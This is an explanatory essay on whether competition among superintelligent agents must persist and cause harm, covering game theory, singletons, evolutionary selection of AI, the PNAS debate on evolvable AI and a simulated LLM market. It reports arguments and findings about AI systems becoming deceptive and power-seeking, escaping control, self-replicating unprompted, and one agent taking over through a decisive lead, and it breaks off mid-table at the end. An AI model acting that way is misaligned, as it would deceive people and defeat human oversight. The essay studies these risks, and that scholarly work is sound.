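# Competition among superintelligent agents: whether it must last and whether it must do harm

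## What would it mean for superintelligent agents to compete?

Superintelligent agents, minds far more capable than any human, would compete if they wanted things that not all of them could have. They might contend for matter and energy, for influence over other agents, or for the acceptance of their ideas. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have written about this possibility since the late 1990s, usually as part of studying where advanced civilisations end up. They repeatedly ask whether such rivalry would ever stop and whether it would have to do damage. These questions are easy to confuse, but answering one settles very little about the other.

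The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in nearly all fields, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skill. Companies and the scientific community don't qualify. They do things that no single person could do, but they are not intellects, and they are much worse than one person at some tasks, such as holding a live conversation. Bostrom's definition does not require a superintelligence to have goals, but competition does. A superintelligent agent far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task and also acts to reach goals. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, thinks these two properties can hardly be separated, since he finds it hard, perhaps impossible, to define rationality without a goal.

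### Two agents and one star

Suppose two superintelligent agents, A and B, both want the whole energy output of a single star, A to run an enormous computation and B to launch probes. They are competing, which means only that they seek something they cannot both have in full, not that they are hostile. Scarcity alone does not create competition. If both agents wanted the energy to go into the same computation, the star's output would be just as limited, but neither would care which of them collected it.

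Energy is a rival good, because a unit that A uses is a unit that B cannot use. A design for a better solar collector is non-rival. Both agents can build from it at once, and the second copy costs almost nothing. (Ideas can still be objects of competition in another way, since an audience has only so much attention to give.)

Competition turns into conflict when agents destroy, seize or threaten instead of producing, trading or persuading. If A outbids B for next year's energy, they are competing, but if A aims a weapon at B's energy collectors, they are in conflict, even if A never fires. Bostrom (2005) points out in *What is a Singleton?* that arms races are expensive even when no war follows, so the costs of conflict include those of threats that are never carried out.

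Suppose the star yields 100 units of energy a year. Dividing that fixed yield is zero-sum, because each unit that A gains is one that B loses. But if A has better collectors and B holds better orbits, they may be able to pool them and catch light that neither could have caught alone. That is positive-sum, since the total grows. If each then diverts energy into weapons to guard its share, that part of their dealings is negative-sum, because it leaves them with less in total than they could have had. Two agents can do all of this in the same year, so it makes little sense to ask whether their competition as a whole is zero-sum.

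Amounts of energy can be added up, but progress toward different goals is hard to add because it has no common unit. For example, nobody knows how many launched probes equal one finished computation. Economists therefore often use a comparison that requires no adding, the Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off, each by its own standard.

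### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard illustration of why two very intelligent agents might settle for less than they could both have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher, whose work appeared as a RAND Corporation report, persuaded a couple of colleagues in early 1950 to play such a game a hundred times in a row. To make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists, Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two suspects who face prison sentences and each decide whether to betray the other. In the version below, two agents each decide whether to arm.

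A and B each choose once, without knowing the other's choice. Each can collect energy, or collect energy and also build weapons, which uses 20 units. Two unarmed agents split the yield of 100 units evenly. So do two armed agents, because neither can dislodge the other, but each ends up with 20 fewer units. An armed agent facing an unarmed one takes 90 units. The numbers are invented, and each cell shows what the agents have left after building any weapons.

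| | B only collects | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A only collects** | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 70 |
| **A arms** | A 70, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

If B only collects, A gets 50 by doing the same and 70 by arming. If B arms, A gets 10 by staying unarmed and 30 by arming. A therefore does better by arming whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both arm and each gets 30. This outcome is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, meaning the only set of choices in which no party could do better by changing its own choice alone. Both agents can see that moving from 30 each to 50 each would be a Pareto improvement, but neither can make the move by itself, because an agent that disarms alone drops to 10.

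Greater intelligence does not directly help A and B here. Even if they understand the table perfectly and predict the result without error, the result will be the same. Intelligence could help only indirectly, by enabling them to make promises that each can trust or to change the payoffs.

Changing the payoffs can be enough to end the conflict. In this example, weapons bring their owner 40 extra units whatever the other agent does: 90 instead of 50 against an unarmed rival, and 50 instead of 10 against an armed one. An agent therefore gains by arming only if weapons use up fewer than 40 units. If they used up 45 units instead of 20, an agent that armed would end with 45 instead of 50 against an unarmed rival, and 5 instead of 10 against an armed one, so neither agent would arm. They would still be competing, because the star would be no bigger and each would still want all of it, but the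 conflict would be gone. Hutter makes a similar claim about history, that economic competition has mostly replaced war because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides.

Among other simplifications, the model treats every unit of energy as equally valuable. An agent for which 10 units meant permanent defeat might arm even if doing so took far more energy. The model also assumes the agents meet only once. Agents that expect to meet again can reward restraint and punish attack, which changes their best choice now.

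### Whether competition lasts

Whether competition must last depends on whether there will always be rivals for something scarce. Competition over the star could stop because one contender removed the other, because the two came to share the same goal, or because there was enough for both. Abundance looks like the least reliable of these for agents whose wants can grow. More stars would help for a while, but Hutter expects agents to quickly use up whatever resources exist.

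At the largest scale, the outcome could be a multipolar world or a singleton. In a multipolar world, several agents hold independent power and none can rule the rest. A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, is a single decision-making order at the highest level that can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy. It can also control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom also counts a moral code, provided that everyone follows it and it enforces itself.

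Whether an agent is a singleton depends on whether any independent agent is close enough to affect it. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies could challenge it. The universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart ever to affect one another. But if A rules one star and B rules another within reach, the world is multipolar, even if each has complete control of its own star.

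A singleton also need not end competition within it. Bostrom compares it with a liberal democratic state, in which many different independent agents pursue their own goals. A singleton ends the contest for the top position, but firms, schools of thought and would-be office-holders could go on competing under it for as long as it lasted, by rules that none of them could overturn. Whether competition will last is therefore two questions, one about supremacy and one about everything else, and someone may well answer no to the first and yes to the second.

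### Who or what competition can harm

Competition can harm the competitors themselves, what they value, and bystanders, meaning anyone else it affects.

Competition harms A and B when each spends 20 units of energy on weapons, and it harms them far more if they use those weapons. But the energy lost does not fully measure the harm, because agents differ in what they count as a loss. An agent that enjoyed building weapons might not count the 20 units as one. Hutter imagines a population shaped by long competition for computing resources, whose agents "like" to fight over them. The winners enjoy the fight and the losers hate it, and he concludes that such a world would probably be neither heaven nor hell for its inhabitants.

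Harm to what the competitors value is harder to see, since everyone may survive. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled colonists who race from star to star. Nobody in his model can enforce ownership of an empty star, so the first to arrive gets it. Eventually the frontier belongs to the colonists who have kept up the highest average speed by putting what they gather into the next launch. Growth at each stop is large, but on average only one of all the seeds launched from a star survives to settle another. Colonists who wanted to use a star for something other than travel would not be at the front, even if nobody fought them. The model shows how a race can use up the resources that made it worth entering. How much of this would happen in reality depends on Hanson's assumptions, above all that colonies act independently and that their values vary or can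 change.

Even a perfect settlement between A and B can harm bystanders. Suppose they surround the star with collectors and share the output equally. Neither has lost anything to the other, and both can pursue the goals they had at the start, but a planet outside the collectors no longer gets any sunlight.

Hutter describes a less sudden version. He distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, from an outward one, in which more and more matter becomes computers. Humans who stayed outside could watch the inward kind from a safe distance, though they would soon stop understanding it. In the outward kind, they would have to compete for resources with agents they could not match, and they could flee only for a time. Hanson replied in a blog post, *Hutter on Singularity*, that displacement need not come so fast. Farmers pushed foragers off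 usable land quickly relative to how fast farming grew, but industry has needed much less land and has left farming in place through many doublings of industrial output. His point depends on whether the newcomers need the resources the bystanders live on, as they do in the case of the star.

Lasting and short-lived competition can each be harmful or harmless. If weapons take 45 units, A and B could compete for the star's output every year until it burned out without ever losing a unit to fighting. If weapons take 20 units, they could waste 40 units between them every year for just as long. Or A might attack once, destroy B along with most of the collectors, and never face a rival again. An observer who saw only the peace that followed could not tell how much had been destroyed. The two might also merge amicably, which would end the rivalry without loss to either but still leave the planet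 dark.

### Who has raised the question

Bostrom was asking about long-run outcomes at about the time he defined superintelligence. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) he described a "convergence thesis", on which advanced civilisations tend towards the same end state wherever they start, and a rival hypothesis, on which they divide into a few diverging tracks. He thought the question was worth asking even without knowing what the end state was. In an answer collected in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) he still left open whether the transition to superintelligence would be abrupt and singular or gradual and multipolar, but he had already judged, in his paper on singletons, that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually.

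Hanson's colonists had no such authority over them. Ten years after that model, Hanson (2008) wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the character of our descendants in space depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, since biological competition as we know it involves only local coordination, within bodies and tribes. Hutter (2012) expected selection to fill a society of artificial agents with those that seek resources. He mentioned a powerful world government or a single collective mind as the more peaceful alternative, though this might severely restrict freedom.

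In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said he was optimistic that coordination could prevent much of the pure waste in competition. But he feared that agents wanting growth for its own sake might outcompete agents with better aims, and he thought the best futures would need limits on that kind of competition. In a December keynote at a San Diego workshop, the AI researcher Beren Millidge contrasted "AI monotheism", where one system takes all the power, with "AI polytheism", where perhaps trillions of systems compete. He argued that competition among agents of roughly equal power tends to produce cooperation, and with it something like human values, although he granted that the systems might still merge into one. Some readers of the transcript doubted that machines that had learned to trust one another would have any reason to include humans.

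## Is competition a law that every population of agents obeys?

A and B compete for their star because, in the example, they want to use the same energy for different things. Some writers make a much stronger claim, that any population of agents will end up competing whatever its members want at the start. Some of them argue from scarcity that agents with unlimited wants must become rivals in a finite world. Others argue from selection, the change in a population when some heritable traits spread faster than others. They expect agents that seek resources to multiply until hardly any other kind is left. In the most ambitious version, which is based on physics, whatever captures the most energy has a natural advantage.

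### Scarcity

The argument from scarcity is nearly true by definition. If A and B can each use any amount of energy, want it for different ends and can reach the same star, they want more than the star can supply, so they are competing. The argument fails for agents with limited wants. Suppose A and B each have a use for only 40 of the star's 100 units a year. Together they take 80 and let 20 radiate into space, and neither has any reason to mind what the other does.

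This peace depends on how many agents there are as well as how much each one wants. If a third agent with the same modest wants arrives, the three want 120 units in total and become rivals, although none is greedier than before. Agents that can copy themselves could create such a shortage at any star.

One reason to expect open-ended wants is that resources and continued existence help with almost any goal. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich trace this idea to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and others. An agent whose only goal is to prove one theorem could still use another thousand computers to check the proof again. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) rejects this reasoning for language models. Living things die without food and energy, and natural selection has removed the organisms that did not pursue survival, growth and reproduction.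 Language models produce text for other people and take their goals from users' prompts, so in his view they have no drive of their own to compete for resources.

Heylighen's point is a reason not to infer greed from intelligence alone. It is less reassuring about superintelligent agents, which by definition act to reach goals, because a developer could give one a goal with no upper limit. The argument from scarcity therefore holds for agents with unlimited wants, or for agents too numerous for their surroundings to support, but it gives no reason to expect either. The argument from selection is meant to provide that reason.

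### How selection works

The biologist Richard Lewontin stated the minimal requirements for natural selection in 1970. In the version that Boudry and Friederich quote, there are three:

- **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
- **Differential propagation.** Individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
- **Heredity.** Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

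Nothing here requires genes or even life. Programs, firms and superintelligent agents could all meet the conditions.

An equation that George Price published in 1970 gives the size of the resulting change. Let *z* be the amount of some trait in an agent, and let *w* be the number of successors it leaves, counting the agent itself if it survives. A bar over a letter means the average across the population. Then, from one generation to the next:

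Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / w̄

The left side is the change in the population's average amount of the trait. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the effect of selection, and it is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more successors. Dividing by w̄ makes success relative, so nothing changes if every agent doubles its number of successors. In the last term, Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between an agent and the average of its successors. The term averages (E) these differences, weighted by each agent's number of successors. It captures change during transmission, for instance because copying errors tend to go in one direction.

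The equation is true of every population that has parents and successors because it is an accounting identity. It does not imply that competition is universal. Whether the covariance is positive, zero or negative depends entirely on the population.

Suppose resource seekers make up 1% of a large population and leave 1.01 successors for every one the others leave. Suppose also that copying is exact, so the last term of Price's equation is zero. The ratio of seekers to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. To reach 99 to 1, it has to grow by a factor of 9,801, which takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.01, or about 924 generations.

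Most of the change comes in the middle of the takeover. Seekers are 2.7% of the population after 100 generations, about 17% after 300, and half after 462. Selection acts fastest when the population is most mixed, so it adds about a hundredth of a percentage point per generation when seekers are at 1% and a quarter of a point when they are at 50%. The whole takeover would last about 23,000 years for humans, with 25 years to a generation, and less than 39 days for software that copied itself every hour.

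Starting at 1% of a large population matters. J. B. S. Haldane showed in the 1920s that a single new mutant with a 1% advantage dies out by chance about 98 times in 100. A small advantage has a large effect once a type is common enough to survive a few bad generations.

### What stops it

If every agent is the same and copies itself exactly, there is no variation and selection cannot begin. But exact copying does not prevent selection in a population that is already mixed. The seekers in the example took over because each passed on the trait intact.

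Unreliable copying can hold seekers back. If one in every hundred successors of a seeker loses the trait, and none of the other agents acquires it, the seekers lose their 1% advantage and dwindle, because 1.01 × 0.99 is 0.9999, which is less than one. Living things avoid this problem by copying their DNA very accurately. Boudry and Friederich cite a mutation rate of at most one in ten billion per base pair per generation. They add that nobody knows whether variation in AI systems will come mainly from copying errors or from changes that designers make on purpose.

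Selection for resource seeking also stops if an agent's resources don't affect how many successors it leaves. A rule of one successor per agent would have this effect, however unequally the agents shared their energy. Organisms do something similar with their own parts. *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes how parts that can replicate only as part of a larger whole have few remaining differences in fitness. Even without such a rule, wealth can fail to produce more descendants. Hutter notes that more intelligent people now tend to have more economic success but fewer children.

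Finally, someone may choose which agents to copy, or correct the copies. Lewontin's conditions still hold, but this changes which traits spread. If a breeder mates only the gentlest dogs, gentleness covaries with number of puppies, and the equation applies to gentleness just as it did to greed.

Even without a breeder, the greediest behaviour may not be the one that spreads. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) study a lineage whose members each choose between two actions. In each generation, only one action succeeds, the same one for every member, and those who chose the other leave no offspring. Suppose the first action succeeds 70% of the time. Taking it gives any one individual the better chance of reproducing, but a lineage whose members all take it has less than a 3% chance of lasting ten generations. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 70% of its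 members take the first action and 30% the second. If the actions are two sources of energy, selection favours a lineage in which some members use the less reliable source.

### The appeal to physics

The mathematician and physical chemist Alfred Lotka argued in 1922 that organisms have an advantage if they are better at capturing energy and directing it toward the survival of their kind. He reasoned that natural selection will tend to increase the total flow of energy through living things as long as some matter and energy remain unused. Later writers turned this into a "maximum power principle" and applied it to ecosystems and economies.

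Lotka's argument depends on selection, so it applies only where the conditions for selection are met. Thermodynamics alone gives no advantage to the agent with the most collectors. If A were the only agent within reach of the star and wanted 40 units, the other 60 would radiate away without breaking any physical law. A large flow of energy doesn't make something a competitor either. Heylighen compares organisms with rivers, hurricanes and flames, which also persist only while energy passes through them. A river that runs dry does nothing to find more water. In his account, evolution turned this kind of outside force into an inner drive, and only things with such a drive seek anything.

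The philosopher Nick Land went further than Lotka in blog essays of the 2010s. He argued that every ultimate value nature has produced began as a means to survival and grew beyond that role. He also argued that merciless selection built everything worth having, and that any relief from selection undoes what it built. If he is right, a population that stops competing will decay.

The last of these claims has a basis in biology. When selection against harmful mutations weakens, they accumulate, and the population's fitness declines through Price's last term. But this happens because biological copying produces errors that no organism can check. An agent that can compare its successor with the original, bit by bit, and discard a faulty copy can hold a trait steady without selection. Land could reply that such an agent will still lose to rivals that kept improving. That may be true, but it is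 again an argument from selection, because it depends on some agents continuing to compete after others stop.

### Hutter's argument and its extension to AI

Hutter predicts that agents whose goal is to acquire computing resources will take over. In his account, people give the first agents many different goals, but eventually the agents build further agents and humans lose control. The resource seekers tend to get more computing resources than the other agents, so they spread while the others perish. Hutter thinks this outcome is predictable partly because it does not depend on the initial goals.

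Hutter's agents meet Lewontin's conditions quite easily. They vary because people tried out different goals. Heredity may be stronger than in biology, because an agent that wants something has good reason to build successors that want it too. It is less certain that agents with more resources will make more successors. An agent could gather a great deal and rarely copy itself, as rich humans have few children. Hutter also exempts a world with one powerful government or one collective mind from his argument.

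In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the argument to current AI development in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. As Boudry and Friederich present his case, AI development already satisfies Lewontin's conditions, since there are many AI systems, they differ in fitness, and developers keep and copy some of their features. He predicts that companies and governments will try to beat their rivals by handing over more and more decisions to the most effective agents they can get. He expects such agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and weakly bound by morality. Altruism evolves in nature mainly where it helps relatives or is reciprocated, and he doubts that either condition will hold between humans and far more capable machines.

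Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions hold but deny that selfishness follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", which places evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how faithfully traits are copied and how far success depends on an individual's own features. Populations in one region of this space evolve like textbook examples, and others are marginal cases. AI development looks marginal in several ways. Companies copy ideas from competitors, so lines of descent mix. Engineers replace whole designs at once instead of making small random changes. Above all, people with some foresight decide which systems to keep.

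Boudry and Friederich compare AI with domesticated animals, which they define as animals whose reproduction humans control. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet breeders made many of them meek, because an aggressive dog was likely to be killed or kept from breeding. They argue that Hendrycks establishes selection in this minimal sense and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses which variants reproduce. They also point to aviation, where fierce competition made flying safer because passengers, regulators and courts punished unsafe airlines.

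Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domestication guarantees safety. Breeders have also produced vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money, Boudry and Friederich would expect much of what Hendrycks fears. So they accept that selection is powerful, but argue that its result depends on who controls reproduction.

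### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed that question in "Evolvable AI", a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises without human control. They think AI development may soon move from the first to the second.

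Their main objection to the comparison with dogs is that AI systems are selected for different traits. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, thousands of years of breeding have made animals easier to control, but selecting AI systems for intelligence makes them better at deceiving humans and escaping. The paper also warns that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. A replicator can do harm even without intelligence, as the rabies virus does by manipulating mammals.

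Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answered that greater ability does not bring a wish to escape. Developers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs now far surpass any grandmaster but are no harder to control. The example supports this less than it seems to, because a chess program models only chess, while a general agent could model the people who decide its future. Müller and his co-authors had also objected that anyone can copy and modify openly released models, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry replied that animals evolved under domestication even though no one was in charge of the thousands of farmers and dog owners, with different tastes, who bred them.

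Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also disagree with Boudry about how to classify the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the better versions become parents of later ones. They see it as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry considers it still a form of breeding, because success depends on coding tests that humans chose. He contrasts it with Tierra, a digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without humans setting the criteria for success. Tierra produced parasites, parasites of those parasites, and arms races, but only inside a sealed environment.

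PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's criticism with a short reply. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their outward behaviour and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves unprompted, or by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They grant that this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but say it makes an ecosystem possible. They want regulators to act before the evidence is complete because the worst outcome is the collapse of human society.

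In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responded that breeders judged animals by outward behaviour for millennia without understanding genetics, and that precaution has downsides too, as in the case of nuclear power. Yet he endorsed a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In the earlier essay, he had called it plausible that some AI systems will one day reproduce in the wild, by accident or through malice. He expects a long arms race to follow, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a final defeat for humans.

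*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a further letter to PNAS, proposes five checks for telling which scenario a system is in: whether it can create new instances by itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in them, whether something varies these, whether some pressure favours certain variants, and whether the system has access to outside resources such as cloud computers. The first four test for Lewontin's conditions. The list does not cover who controls the pressure, however, and Boudry and his critics agree that the outcome depends on this.

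### An experiment in a simulated market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a population that met Lewontin's conditions. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents were the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each round, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem, which was to subtract one product of five-digit numbers from another.

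Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In the accuracy market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the token market, there was no fine for wrong answers, but the agent paid one unit for each token, or fragment of text, it wrote. The experimenters removed agents whose balance fell below zero. To replace each one, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation. The agents never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory, so none could have planned to win.

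The researchers also ran a neutral condition with no money at all. They removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen ones. In Price's terms, this leaves the transmission term in place but takes away any systematic covariance between an agent's behaviour and its number of successors. The team ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

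| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy market** | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| **Token market** | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| **Neutral condition** | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The payment rules explain the direction of change. In the accuracy market, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The average agent lost about 215 units a round at first and gained about 70 by the end, as prompts that told the model to work step by step and check its calculations became more common. In the token market, the surviving prompts told the model to be silent and fast. That market neither penalized nor rewarded errors, but agents that wrote less were also less accurate. The correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, so selection for one also changed the other.

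Selection may not account for all of the accuracy market's improvement. In the neutral condition, which had no selection, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points, apparently because rewritten prompts tended to be more elaborate. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117), but with only ten runs Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out a bias in the rewriting. The neutral runs also replaced agents nearly three times as often as the accuracy market did, which gave any such bias more chances to build up. The accuracy market still ended with significantly higher accuracy than the neutral condition (94% against 67%), so selection contributed to the improvement, but its token use was not significantly higher. The evidence for selection is much clearer in the token market, where accuracy fell to 10% even though rewriting alone, if anything, raised it.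 In eight of the token market's ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

The experiment is useful mainly because it shows that selection drastically changed agents that had no greed or foresight and did not interact. Selection spread whatever behavior each market rewarded, which was careful work in one case and terse guessing in the other, but it did not make the agents seek resources. The experimenters supplied the market rules, the copying and the fixed number of places, and they used one model on one kind of task. The result therefore shows that these conditions are sufficient for selection, but not how often AI systems will meet them outside a laboratory.

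### Agents that choose their successors

Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would matter much for superintelligent agents. In their view, agents far more capable than humans could design their own successors, so they would have little reason to submit to such a clumsy process. They see human history as a sign of this trend, since people have brought crops, livestock and to some extent their own reproduction under deliberate control.

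This is convincing about what happens within one agent's line of successors. A can decide what its own descendants will want and check every copy, but it does not decide what B's descendants will want. Suppose there is no random mutation in either lineage, and every successor is exactly what its parent intended. B's lineage puts all its energy into settling new stars, while A's keeps some for computation, so B's grows 1% faster per generation. If the two start out equal, B's lineage will still make up 99% of the total after 462 generations.

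Deliberate choice can also select the wrong behaviour. In a further part of their model, Lo and Zhao let agents generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning works well, this adapts a population faster than natural selection does, but if the test measures the wrong thing, searching through more variants brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner. Natural selection can correct the population, though perhaps slowly, because it acts on actual outcomes rather than test scores. So intelligent design can operate within lineages while natural selection operates between them.

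Even then, B's growing share does not by itself make A and B competitors. While empty stars are plentiful, A's lineage may also be growing and may have everything it wants. Selection changes proportions, but it produces competition only where one lineage's growth takes something that another wanted. If B's lineage never slows down, this will eventually happen, because the stars within reach are finite. Selection can also create scarcity by filling a population with agents whose wants are open-ended, since such agents will make almost any supply scarce.

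That combination is the most defensible form of the claim, but it is far from a law, because it applies only when several lineages reproduce independently, some keep growing faster than others, resources can be turned into successors, and room is limited. Two agents that each wanted 40 units and made no copies would not meet these conditions, however intelligent they were. Neither would a population in which a single authority decided how often every lineage could reproduce, provided that no lineage could escape its control.

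## Could one agent, or an agreement among all of them, end competition?

An authority that controlled how often every lineage could reproduce would be a singleton. It could arise if one agent outgrew all the others combined, if rivals bound themselves to a common order, or if they merged into one. Any of these would end the contest for supremacy, at least for a while. How long would depend on problems that every large power faces, such as disloyal subordinates and slow communication, and on whether other agents exist within reach.

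### A lead over everyone else combined

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one agent dominate the world completely. In his earlier paper on singletons, he argued that an agent with a big enough technological lead could stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies its security depended on.

Being the strongest agent is not enough to end competition. If A has 40% of all military strength and B, C and D have 20% each, A can beat any one of them but not all three together. Millidge sees a big gap between being "more powerful than anybody" and being "more powerful than everybody", and he expects coalition politics when the strongest agent is between the two.

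How quickly a leader could cross the gap depends on the pattern of growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a toy model in which two economies follow the same curve, e^(t^n), but one is further along it. Suppose the leader is one unit of time ahead. If n = 1, both grow at the same constant rate and the leader stays about 2.7 times as large. If n = 2, growth keeps accelerating and the ratio is e^(2t+1), which is 2.7 at the start, 20 at t = 1 and almost 150 at t = 2. Against ten followers of equal size, this leader would at first be much smaller than all ten combined, but it would be larger than them by about t = 0.65.

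No real economy can follow such a curve for long. If growth slows near a common ceiling, the followers will catch up unless the leader has already used its lead to stop them. Millidge thinks most returns to intelligence diminish, which would make a runaway lead unlikely.

An agent could also gain a lead by reaching resources in space first. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so an agent that collected 1% of that output would have about 20 million times the energy that reaches the Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that such an agent could dominate everyone else without attacking them or making them poorer in absolute terms.

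An attempt to end competition by taking over could start a war. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues that if a takeover looks imminent, other powers have a reason to destroy the leader first. They have this reason even if the takeover is impossible, as long as they believe it is coming.

### A common order that binds everyone

The best-known argument that rivals will eventually accept a common authority is about states. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, defines a world state as an organisation with a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. It would not need a single army or a president, and he thinks something like a completed European Union, extended to the whole world, would qualify.

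Wendt, a scholar of international relations, describes five stages. Each of the first four has a weakness that pushes the world towards the next:

| Stage | What states accept | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| **System of states** | Nothing; any state may conquer any other | Conquered peoples break away, and equals wear each other out |
| **Society of states** | Each state's right to exist, though limited war is still allowed | War becomes more destructive, and citizens do not want to die in it |
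| **World society** | A duty to settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help the victim of a state that breaks the peace |
| **Collective security** | A duty to defend one another | Any state can still leave and rearm |
| **World state** | An authority that can enforce the peace | |

The growing destructiveness of war drives part of this process, but Wendt does not think it is enough. Nuclear powers can deter one another, so they may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. And agents that do not trust each other may be unable to create the authority that would make trust possible. He therefore adds a second motive, the desire for recognition. People and groups want others to treat them as subjects with rights, and he argues that they will keep struggling until an enforceable law guarantees this. By the same argument, a despotic world state would fail, because the people it refused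 to recognise would try to break away.

Wendt allows for setbacks and guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years, though his argument does not depend on the date. The political scientist Shannon (2005) replied that a world state is not inevitable, in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*. Shannon objects that Wendt neglects human choice while also relying on it, and that calling the outcome inevitable distracts from the conditions that might make it possible.

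The argument is weaker for superintelligent agents. An agent that wants only energy may not care whether anyone recognises it. Wendt's first stage could also end with a much stronger state conquering the rest. He expects the conquered to rebel, but a ruler that could design its subjects' wants could leave out the wish to rebel. Even a human ruler might no longer need willing supporters. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who can desert them, and that automated armies and bureaucracies would remove this check.

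Agreements might become easier to enforce, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two powers could build a treaty into their automated militaries and verify that the other had done so, or hand enforcement to a machine that neither controls. Whether such promises would be credible is an open question, and it bears on why agents fight at all. The self-enforcing moral code that Bostrom counts as a singleton would not need a founding treaty. If the code requires agents to favour others who follow it, and enough of them do so and can detect cheats, the remaining agents will gain by joining.

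### Merging two agents into one

Superintelligent agents might have an option that states do not, which is to replace themselves with one agent that pursues both their goals. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows what such an agent would have to be like if the merger were to waste nothing. A policy, meaning a complete plan of what to do in every situation, is Pareto optimal for A and B if no other policy would be a Pareto improvement on it. Critch proves that the Pareto-optimal policies are those that maximise

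*w*ₐ × E(*U*ₐ) + *w*ᵦ × E(*U*ᵦ)

for some weights *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ that are at least zero and add up to one. Here E(*U*ₐ) is the utility that A expects from the policy and E(*U*ᵦ) is the utility that B expects.

The proof relies on the merged agent's ability to choose between plans at random. If it can follow plan P or plan Q, it can also toss a coin between them, so the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a region on a graph with no dents in its outer edge. A straight line can be drawn through any point on that edge so that the whole region lies on one side, and the slope of the line gives the ratio of the weights.

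A and B must still agree on the weights, which the theorem does not determine. Their choice will depend on what each could get without a deal. Suppose each agent's utility is the square root of the energy it receives, so each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. If they fight over their star, A will end up with 25 of the 100 units, for a utility of 5, and B with 4 units, for a utility of 2. The fight will destroy the rest. If they merge, the new agent can devote all 100 units to their two goals.

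Many divisions would leave both better off than fighting. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers will choose the one with the largest product of their gains:

| Energy for A's goal and B's goal | A's gain over fighting | B's gain over fighting | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50 and 50** | 2.07 | 5.07 | 10.5 |
| **64 and 36** | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| **80 and 20** | 3.94 | 2.47 | 9.7 |

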